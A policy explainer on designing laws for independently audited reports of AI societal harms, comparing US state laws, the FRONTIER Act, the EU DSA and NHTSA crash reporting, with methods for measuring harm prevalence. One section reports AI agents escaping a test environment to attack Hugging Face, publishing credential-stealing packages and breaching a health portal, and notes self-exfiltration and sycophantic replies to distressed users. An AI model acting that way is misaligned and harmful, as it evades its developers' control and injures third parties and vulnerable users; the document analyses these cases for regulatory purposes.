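# Mandatory, independently audited reports on the societal harms of AI: what a law would have to specify

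## What the duty would be and what the law already requires

Mandatory, independently audited harm reporting is a proposed form of regulation for the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would have a legal duty to measure the harm its systems do in society and to report the results at regular intervals. An outside auditor would check the report. A government body would then receive the full report, and the public would see part of it. The plan resembles company accounting, where a firm prepares its own figures, an auditor signs an opinion on them, and a regulator can act if they are false.

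No country requires all of these steps for AI, though existing laws require several of them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers publish safety information and report serious incidents, and Illinois has added a yearly outside audit, but these laws concern disasters. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, covers everyday harm to users and society and requires audits of the largest services. The EU first applied its strictest rules, those for the largest services, to a chatbot in August 2026, and the resulting duties begin in January 2027.

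Each link depends on the one before it. An auditor can do little to check a figure that nobody has defined, and an official who receives an unaudited figure has only the company's word that it is accurate.

### Societal harm and catastrophic risk

Societal harm means damage to people or institutions from the ordinary use or misuse of AI systems. It includes self-harm, fraud, discrimination and job loss, and it usually consists of many separate cases, such as the suicide of a 16-year-old in California that press reports have connected with a chatbot. Catastrophic risk is a term from American laws on "frontier" models, those whose training takes very large amounts of computing power. It means the risk of a single incident with mass casualties or very large property damage. For example, a model might give a terrorist group help with a biological weapon that the group could not have found elsewhere,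 and the attack might kill more than 50 people.

Societal harm is much easier to miss than a biological attack, which a regulator would learn about without statistical reports. If a new model gave dangerous replies to suicidal users slightly more often than the old one, each affected family would know about its own tragedy but not the wider pattern, so detecting the increase would require counting such replies across millions of conversations.

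At present only the developer can do that counting. Chatbot conversations aren't public, so researchers can't collect them as they would social media posts. The company has the text, the date, the model version and whatever age the user gave. It also knows the total number of conversations, which is needed to work out how common harmful ones are.

State attorneys general, like other outsiders, lacked these data when they wrote to AI companies in December 2025. Their letter lists deaths, hospitalizations for psychosis, domestic violence and poisonings, and supports the list mostly with news stories, along with a court order and a medical case report (Attorneys General, 2025). This evidence is enough to show that there is something to investigate, but not whether such harms happen to one user in ten thousand or one in ten million, or whether the rate is rising.

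Developers also lack some of the information about harm. A company can see that a user wrote about suicide, but hospitals and coroners hold the records of any attempt or death that followed.

### The state laws and the federal bill

The table shows the law as of early September 2026. The dates for the three state laws come from the accounting firm KPMG (2026) and from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note by the law firm Skadden.

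| Law or bill | Status | Harm in scope | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Optional |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | Optional |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026, still in committee in September | Catastrophic risk | Yearly, with further checks on the largest developers |
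| EU, DSA (for ChatGPT) | Designated 31 August 2026, duties apply by January 2027 | Systemic risks to society | Yearly |

According to KPMG, the state laws all aim to reduce catastrophic risks by making developers publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as appearing to be deliberately coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois the audit.

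The audit requirement was the hardest part to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, describes how New York and California dropped it. New York's first version required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. In both states, developers now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois made the audit compulsory despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

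A bill in Congress would shift regulation of this field to the federal government. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has sponsors from both parties, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require published safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly compliance audits. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private body, called an independent verification organization, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee.

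How far any of this reaches depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the bill, the risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
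- act, with no meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

Suppose a chatbot's replies contributed to the suicides of two hundred users over a year. The total is four times the threshold for deaths, but each death is a separate incident, so none meets the threshold. The cases would probably also fail the bill's conduct requirement. Some states make it a crime to push a person into suicide, as the Attorneys General point out, but the bill lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft.

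Fraud comes a little closer to meeting the definition. The bill counts theft by false pretense, so it would cover an AI agent that swindled a bank out of more than $1 billion in one operation without human supervision. It would not cover ordinary fraud, in which a criminal directs the scheme, uses a chatbot to write convincing messages, and takes money from thousands of victims one at a time. Job loss and discrimination fail the first requirement because they are neither physical injury nor damage to property.

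The state laws give the same result. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, has the same figures of 50 people and one billion dollars, and Levi and colleagues report the same measure for Illinois, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions in all three state laws nearly identical. A developer could therefore comply with all three and pass its Illinois audit without counting any cases of self-harm.

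### What Congress would leave to the states

If Congress does not require reports on societal harm, a state might. The FRONTIER Act would limit that option through preemption, the rule by which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the sponsors mean. The sponsors say they want one national standard for catastrophic risk instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026).

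States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate how other businesses and users deploy AI, and set rules for their own purchases. They could also pass laws to protect minors from harm by AI systems, and the bill specifically mentions content promoting self-harm.

It is unclear whether the bill would displace a state law on societal harm reporting. The bill ties its limits on transparency and auditing to catastrophic risks, so they would not seem to cover a state law that required an audited yearly figure for, say, the share of adult users who show signs of suicidal intent. The wording on incident reporting is looser. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and gives a "material failure of a safety mitigation" as one example, without mentioning catastrophe. If a state required a report each time an adult died after a chatbot's self-harm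 safeguard had failed, a developer could argue that the federal act had displaced that requirement. The act would not displace the same requirement for users under 18.

The exception for deployment might not help the state, since it protects rules for deployers and users, and OpenAI both develops its models and runs the service. Under the bill, a company that does both counts as a developer. A court might still side with the state because the sponsors describe the whole act as being about catastrophic risk. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "catastrophic" to the incident clause.

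The bill is nevertheless narrower than the draft before it. In June 2026 the same two sponsors circulated the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In remarks carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, objected that existing state laws did far more for child safety and consumer protection than the draft would.

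### The European route

CSIS finds that every American frontier AI bill sets a high threshold of deaths or economic damage, while the EU also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The EU's audit duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), not from the AI Act, its general law on AI, which does not require outside evaluation of models.

The DSA has a tier for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, placed ChatGPT in that tier as a "very large online search engine". It was the first generative AI service in the tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates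 ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). It must then assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

It is less clear whether the Commission designated all of ChatGPT or only its search function. ChatGPT meets the DSA's definition of a search engine because it can search the web. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the search function's users in the EU at 159.1 million, only a fraction of all ChatGPT users there. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the functions. But there is a precedent for reading the designation as covering only search, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and left out its messaging.

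Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the DSA could cover the chat function, because it requires a company to assess "related systems" along with its service, and the chat function may be one. The underlying difficulty, according to João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam quoted by The Next Web, is that the DSA was written for material that other people produce, while ChatGPT is partly a search engine, partly a platform and partly something like a publisher of its own content.

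For societal harm, the central uncertainty is whether the Commission will confine the duties to search. ChatGPT runs a web search when a user asks for today's train times, but it may never run one while a teenager talks to it for three hours about wanting to die. Most of the cases in the attorneys general's letter are conversations of this second kind. If the duties cover only search, the Commission's first audit of a chatbot could miss the conversations that caused the most alarm.

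The designation will reduce the developer's control over the data. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that once the duties begin in January 2027, researchers vetted by the authorities can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. Other researchers will have a right only to what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which is probably not much because conversations are private.

### The demand for audited reports and the case against

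American state attorneys general have come close to asking for the whole chain. On 9 December 2025 they sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Character Technologies. Forty-two attorneys general joined it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The letter concerned "delusional" output and "sycophantic" output, which flatters users or feeds their doubts and anger to win approval. The attorneys general quoted chatbots that had told disturbed users they were sane.

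The Attorneys General wanted the companies to commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026. Under several of these, companies would submit their models to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review, and share regular child safety assessments with auditors and regulators. Companies would also log incidents publicly and publish summary statistics on complaints about sycophancy.

These requests contain nearly every part of an audited reporting duty, but the audits would cover the models and not the complaint statistics. A company whose complaint form was hard to find or use would report fewer complaints and so look safer. The letter is not legally binding, but its signatories warn that companies without adequate safeguards may be breaking existing state laws on consumer protection, defective products and children's privacy.

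Opponents of mandates object to the cost. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, lists New York's RAISE Act among the worst state AI policies and complains of "mountains of paperwork" and unclear reporting requirements. A harm report would take more work than the RAISE Act requires, since a company would have to build and maintain ways of detecting each harm and pay someone to test them. That could be prohibitive for a small firm, but the objection is weaker against a law like that of Illinois, whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

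The complaint about unclear requirements is harder to answer, because methods for measuring these harms are immature. The attorneys general's letter, for example, defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". That definition covers both a chatbot giving the wrong year for a battle and one telling a man in psychosis that he is perfectly sane. Two companies that counted such outputs in good faith could publish figures a thousandfold apart, and the company that searched harder would look worse. This is a good reason not to pass a law that simply demands figures on harm, but it is a weaker objection to a law that names a few harms and specifies how companies must count them.

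The remaining objection is that a new law would duplicate existing requirements. On catastrophic risk, the states have partly met this objection by passing laws so alike that OpenAI, according to MultiState, has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The three state laws and the federal bill require little on societal harm, so a new law would mainly overlap with European requirements. From 2027, the DSA requires OpenAI to prepare a risk assessment and pay for an audit. An American legislature could accept the same assessment and audit, but it would still need figures for American users, including figures on the chat function, whether or not the Commission decides that the DSA covers that function.

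## Which companies report, on what, and when

A law requiring audited figures on societal harm must specify which companies have to produce them. Existing laws select companies by the computing power they use for training, their revenue and spending, or their number of users. The number of users is the best rough guide to how much everyday harm a company could do, but the American laws on frontier AI don't use it.

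### Compute, money and users

The first test in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act is computing power. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the EU AI Act's threshold at 10^25. A compute threshold suits catastrophic risk fairly well, because the models most able to help with a weapon tend to be those that took the most computing to train. It is a poor test for societal harm, because a lonely teenager can become attached to a small model as easily as to a large one.

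The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) predicts that more efficient methods will soon produce models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations that outperform today's best. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years and take such advances into account. But the U.S. House of Representatives text would let the official only raise the threshold, and more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

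Tests of money then narrow the group. The Illinois line of $500 million in yearly revenue also appears in the laws of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note. The FRONTIER Act looks at the previous three years and has two tiers:

- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit.
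- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organization.

The lower tier's low revenue threshold means it can cover laboratories that spend heavily before they have much to sell. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned $100 million over the three years would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one.

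The DSA instead sets its threshold by number of users, at 45 million a month in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users there in the six months to September 2025, according to *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026).

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American compute threshold, and uses it to build a companion app that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Each month 60 million people in the EU and 40 million in the United States talk to it, some of them in despair, and the company's annual revenue is $800 million. No American frontier law would apply to this company. Its revenue is well above the Illinois threshold, but the revenue test matters only for companies that have already passed the compute test. A test based on the number of users would easily cover it.

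The DSA might still miss the app, because its strictest tier covers only online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT qualified through its web search, and Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it also resembles a platform because users can make and share their own versions of it. A companion app may have neither feature. An American law could avoid this problem by applying a user threshold directly to chatbots. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. The same share of the American population would be about 34 million, a threshold that would cover the companion app.

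The law would also have to define "user". Under the DSA, a person counts as a user of a search engine only after submitting a query and seeing indexed information in reply. ChatGPT automatically searches for some messages and not others, so OpenAI could lower its count by making the model search less often. A simpler rule would count everyone who sends the chatbot a message in a given month.

Companies can adjust to any threshold. Brookings reports concern that developers will stop just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay under $500 million. They would be less willing to turn away paying users to stay under a threshold based on user numbers.

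A reporting threshold based on the number of users misses systems that affect people who never use them. If 500 employers buy an AI tool that ranks job applicants, the tool has only a few thousand users but may rank ten million people. To decide which companies must report on hiring discrimination, a law should count the applicants.

### Models that other companies run

These tests assume that the company that trains a model also runs the service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but often another firm runs it. A small company might pay a developer for access to a model and build a tutoring app for children on it. The text of each conversation passes through the developer's servers, but the developer may not know that the user is 12, or that the same child has come back every night for a month. The tutoring company knows both, but it may not know that ten other apps built on the same model have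 the same problems.

A sensible law would therefore require each company to report on what it can see. The app company would report on its users, and the developer would report on patterns across its customers. The app company would also have to tell the developer about serious cases, which their contract could require.

Open-weight models are harder to cover. Their developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can test the model before release and collect complaints, but it doesn't see those conversations, so it can't report how often the model encourages self-harm in actual use. Requiring that figure from developers would amount to banning open weights. The duty to report it has to fall on the companies that offer the model to the public, at least the large ones, which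 leaves private use at home unreported.

The FRONTIER Act leaves it unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has "trained" a frontier model and so become a frontier developer. When the Act measures computing power, it adds later fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) to the original training run. If an AI companion company downloaded a very large open-weight model and spent $20,000 on fine-tuning, the resulting model would therefore be above the threshold. Congress should settle whether such a company is a frontier developer, since the answer could extend the Act to thousands of small firms.

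### The harms on the list

The DSA has the broadest existing list of societal harms. Its Article 34 requires the largest services to assess systemic risks in four categories. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that, in all four, ChatGPT raises concerns as serious as those raised by the big platforms and search engines.

- **Illegal content.** On a social network this is mostly material that users post. A chatbot can produce it, for example by writing a message that impersonates a bank or by making a sexual image of a real child.
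- **Fundamental rights.** These include privacy, free expression, the rights of the child and freedom from discrimination. A chatbot could violate them by rating a job application lower when the name at the top suggests an ethnic minority.
- **Elections, public debate and public security.** A chatbot might give voters the wrong date for an election, or write thousands of false comments for a political campaign.
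- **Health and well-being.** This category covers public health, the protection of minors, gender-based violence and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being. The cases of suicide and delusion that alarmed the attorneys general belong here.

Job loss doesn't fit well into any of the four categories, so a legislature that wanted figures on it would have to add one. The developer would be a poor source for many of those figures because it can't see which workers its customers have dismissed.

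Article 34 also doesn't specify whether a company should count conversations, complaints or people when it assesses the listed risks. That is adequate for a written risk assessment, but not for a figure that an auditor can check. Its list of risks would work best as the report's table of contents, with at least one harm metric under each heading.

### Caused, contributed to, or associated with

Suppose a 19-year-old discusses suicide with a chatbot for several weeks and then dies. A few words in the law determine whether the company must report the death.

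If the law covers deaths that the chatbot *caused*, the company will probably report nothing. It would have to conclude that the young man would otherwise have lived, and it could reasonably say that nobody knows. Reports would come several years after court judgments.

If the law covers deaths to which the chatbot *contributed*, more cases qualify, but someone has to judge each one. At first the company's lawyers will do this, and they have good reason to decide that the contribution was small. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, requiring that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. The EU's AI Act is looser and counts incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to the harm.

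If the law covers deaths *associated with* use of the chatbot, nobody has to judge whether the chatbot caused them. The company reports any death it learns of that followed use within a set time. For a popular chatbot, this would include many deaths it did not cause. About one person in 10,000 in the EU dies by suicide each year. At that rate, around 16,000 of the 159 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A law can reduce the number of reports by covering only people who had discussed suicide with the chatbot in, say, the 30 days before they died. Some of those reports would be about people whom the chatbot had urged to call a helpline.

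Association is still the best test for deciding what to report, as long as nobody treats the total as a count of deaths the chatbot caused. Two companies can apply it the same way, and an auditor can check whether they did. LawAI makes a similar argument about catastrophic incidents, preferring observable events to a developer's opinion about whether risk has increased. Once a death is reported, investigators can look for its cause using evidence the company lacks, such as medical records and the death rate among similar people who didn't use the product.

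### Incident reports and periodic reports

An incident report follows a single event, while a periodic report is due on a fixed date regardless of events. The frontier laws rely mainly on incident reports, with deadlines that differ considerably. Brookings lists California's deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists those in Illinois. The European deadlines come from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that sets out how a developer can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI has signed the code.

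| Rule | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent threat to the public |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; 10 days for a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

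Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour period begins once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The 24-hour report goes to a law enforcement agency.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. LawAI points out that in California, even the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition for stolen weights and for loss of control of a model. Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act would require a report on the 19-year-old's death. The EU's AI Act might, because its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person.

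Even the European definition misses harm that is small for each person. Suppose an update makes a chatbot with 40 million users slightly too likely to endorse investment schemes. Over the next year, one in 2,000 users follows its advice into a fraud and loses $400, so 20,000 people lose a total of $8 million. No single loss would count as serious harm to property, and most victims would blame the fraudster or themselves. The company could report nothing and still comply with every incident rule in the table. Quarterly reports of the share of financial conversations in which the chatbot endorsed a known type of fraud would show the change within months.

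A law on societal harm therefore needs to require periodic reports and specify what goes into them. Under California's law and the FRONTIER Act, large developers must normally send the government a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. LawAI notes that a developer can limit what California learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly. A quarterly report on self-harm would have the same flaw if the company could choose how thoroughly to investigate.

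Incident reports would still be useful for new or sudden problems. If a chatbot starts giving children instructions for a dangerous game, the regulator should hear about it within days, before anyone has thought of a metric for it.

### How the EU could have missed the Hugging Face attack

An incident rule can also fail in the field it was written for. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on their own, were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. According to LawAI, EU law may not clearly have required it to tell the AI Office.

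The first difficulty is that the Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody died, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and there was no sign of a sufficiently serious violation of rights. The attack also didn't damage any physical objects, which is what "property" seems to mean in this context.

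The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the code of practice has similar wording. Neither text binds companies or courts. LawAI thinks the wording covers attacks by a model, as in this case, as well as attacks on a model, such as the theft of its weights, though on a quick reading the guidelines seem to concern only the latter. LawAI bases this partly on the guidelines' mention of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment.

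Unreleased models are a further problem, because the AI Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and it is unclear whether it covers models used only internally. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. In LawAI's view, Sol's role brought the whole incident within the Act, including what the internal model had done. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that it did not have to report the incident.

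Other cases suggest that the unclear rule matters in practice. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects the unclear rule was part of the reason. The EU wrote its definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it when it added rules for the underlying models. A law on societal harm should list its own reportable events, because borrowing a definition from a frontier law could repeat the mistake.

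### The crash order for automated vehicles

The closest American precedent is the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Since 2021 the order has required companies to report certain crashes, but only companies that the agency names, currently 106. It covers vehicles with automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and vehicles with "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive.

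NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current triggers. A company must report a crash on a public road within five days of learning about it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash, and if the crash had one of these results:

- a death;
- someone's transport to a hospital for treatment;
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car;
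- the opening of an air bag;
- for automated driving systems only, the towing of a vehicle.

Companies list less serious crashes of automated driving systems in a report due on the 15th of the following month. These are crashes in which the company expects property damage to exceed $1,000, and those with less damage in which the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The 30-second rule tests for association, so the company doesn't have to decide whether the software was at fault, and it can't avoid a report by blaming a driver who took the wheel two seconds before impact. It must also report unverified allegations, including those it finds in a lawsuit or a newspaper. An AI law could copy these requirements closely, with a window of days instead of seconds.

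The agency loosened the order with an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Until then, some reports were due within one day, companies filed monthly reports even when they had no crashes, and several companies often had to report the same crash. The amendment ended all three practices, added the $1,000 test, shortened the form and required updates only when a company had new information. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the yearly work fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The new total covers about 9,600 reports at two hours each and equals roughly ten full-time jobs across the whole industry.

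Reports that take little effort to file have helped alert the agency to problems. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, a self-driving company, over crashes in Texas in which the software had trouble with tasks such as changing lanes. It did so after studying video footage and the reports Avride had filed under the order, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington.

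The same reports can't show whose cars are safer, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to submit the number of vehicles they operate or the miles those vehicles drive. A company that reports 100 crashes looks worse than one that reports 20, but if the first drove 50 million miles and the second drove 2 million, the first had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 10. Several commenters asked for changes to the order in 2026, but the agency kept it as it was. It declined to add mileage because it designed the order as an early warning of defects and can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also declined to require reports of near misses, which LawAI wants for AI.

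Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. A car that sends detailed data to its maker will produce more reports than one that sends none, even if both crash equally often. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organization, notes that Ford's data systems for monitoring its BlueCruise driving assistant were not designed to send crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants the duty to report to apply to any maker with the technical ability to detect crashes, whether or not it uses that ability. NHTSA kept the existing rule, under which the duty begins when the company receives information from any source.

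The stricter rule would be better for chatbots. A developer that runs its own service already holds the conversations, so it shouldn't be able to avoid reporting harms by not searching for them. Its total numbers of users and conversations are the equivalent of mileage, and a law would only need to require the developer to report them alongside the harms.

NHTSA also rejected proposals for independent verification of crash reports, partly because checking them would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. That reasoning is sound for incident reports, and an AI law could likewise let companies submit them unaudited. The periodic figures can be delayed a few weeks for an audit, and people will use them to compare companies.

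## Measuring harm to the people who use the systems

A periodic report on self-harm would contain figures such as the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent in a given week. A company can't read every conversation, so it has to estimate the share from a sample. Social media companies already publish estimates of this kind, and a law on chatbots could borrow much of their method.

### Prevalence on social media

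The easiest figure for a social network to publish is the number of posts it removes, but that number is hard to interpret. If a network removes 2 million hateful posts in spring and 3 million in summer, its users may have posted more hate, or its filters may have caught more of it. The count also gives a post that nobody saw the same weight as one that a million people saw.

A better measure is prevalence, which on social media means the share of views that showed harmful content. The company takes a random sample of views, and reviewers judge whether the content in each one broke the rules. If 12 of 10,000 sampled views showed hate speech, the estimated prevalence is 0.12%. Meta, which owns Facebook, uses this measure, and YouTube has a similar one called the violative view rate. Because the sample includes posts that the filters missed, a company can't improve its figure by searching less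 thoroughly.

The estimate is subject to sampling error. With only 12 cases in the sample, the true prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.21%. A sample a hundred times as large would narrow the range to 0.11–0.13%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI companies should publish the same kind of report. For each type of harmful output, a company would define the harm, explain how it detects it and state how often it occurred in the period. It would also describe its safeguards and give evidence of how well they work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection that analyzing every conversation would be too expensive by saying that a small sample is enough to estimate how often a harm occurs. That is true of common problems, such as wrong answers to legal questions, but rare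 ones require a fairly large sample. If one user in 700 shows a warning sign, a sample of 10,000 users would contain about 14 cases.

A reviewer can usually judge a social network post on its own, but the meaning of a chatbot's reply can depend on what came before it. "They don't understand you the way I do" might be a joke in one conversation, while in another it might come after three weeks in which a teenager has stopped talking to her parents. A metric for chatbots therefore has to cover whole conversations, and sometimes a user's whole history, as well as single messages.

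### From conversations to a figure

Suppose a law requires a company to report the share of its adult American users who show signs of suicidal intent each week. The company could produce the figure in six steps:

1. The company writes down what counts as a sign. The definition has to separate a man who says he has bought pills for tonight from a student who asks why Romeo kills himself. It also has to settle harder cases, such as a woman who writes that her family would be better off without her.
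2. Engineers train a classifier, a program that reads a conversation and predicts whether it meets the definition.
3. The company draws a random sample of the users who were active that week and runs the classifier on their conversations.
4. Clinicians or trained reviewers read some of these conversations, including some that the classifier did not flag, and label them without knowing the classifier's result.
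5. Statisticians use the labels to work out how often the classifier is wrong, and correct its total.
6. The company reports the corrected figure with an error range, for example "0.15%, and very probably between 0.12% and 0.19%".

The human labels are essential. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software can pick out the conversations about medicine, but an expert has to decide whether the chatbot's advice was wrong. If software could do that reliably, the company would use it to stop the bad advice.

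Two companies could follow all six steps and still publish figures that nobody can compare, because they had counted different things. The law therefore has to fix the following:

- The unit. A woman who sends 40 desperate messages in one night is one user, one conversation or 40 messages.
- The denominator. A company could divide the number of users at risk by all its users, or only by those who discussed their health. The second figure would be much higher.
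- The period. If 0.15% of users show a sign each week, the share over a year is still 0.15% if they are always the same people. If they are different people every week, it is nearly 8%.
- The age group. An overall figure of 0.15% could mean 0.1% of adults and 0.6% of teenagers, if a tenth of the users are teenagers.
- The language. A classifier that engineers trained mostly on English may miss half the suicidal messages in Tagalog, and a low figure for the Philippines would then show only that the classifier works badly there.
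- The model version. If a company replaces its model in the middle of a quarter, a single figure for the quarter could average a safe model with a dangerous one.

There is a good case for reporting harms to old users separately, as well as harms to young ones. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that companies miss most harms because they test general-purpose systems as if every user were a typical adult. They list five user traits that turn a system's behavior into injury, including a weak grasp of what the system is and a reduced ability to stop using it. In their scheme, four of the five traits are elevated in people over 65, more than in any other age group, yet nearly all existing protections are for children. The scheme is theoretical, but reporting by age group would be an easy way to find out whether it is right.

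### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier misses some users who are at risk and flags some who are not. When a harm is rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases, because almost everyone the classifier examines is fine. The company has to correct for both types of error, and the calculation needs four quantities:

- *p* is the true prevalence, the share of users who really show the sign.
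- *r* is the raw flag rate, the share of users whom the classifier flags.
- *Se* is the sensitivity, the share of users with the sign whom the classifier flags.
- *Sp* is the specificity, the share of users without the sign whom the classifier correctly leaves alone.

The flagged users consist of the real cases that the classifier catches and the false alarms:

r = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving this for *p* gives the correction, which epidemiologists use for medical screening tests and call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

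p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

A hypothetical chatbot has a million weekly users, of whom 0.15% show signs of suicidal intent. Its classifier detects these signs with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Users with the sign | Users without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 999 | 2,349 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 997,501 | 997,651 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

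The classifier flags about 0.235% of users, well above the true rate of 0.15%, and more than four in ten of those flags are wrong. The correction gives (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0015, which is the true rate.

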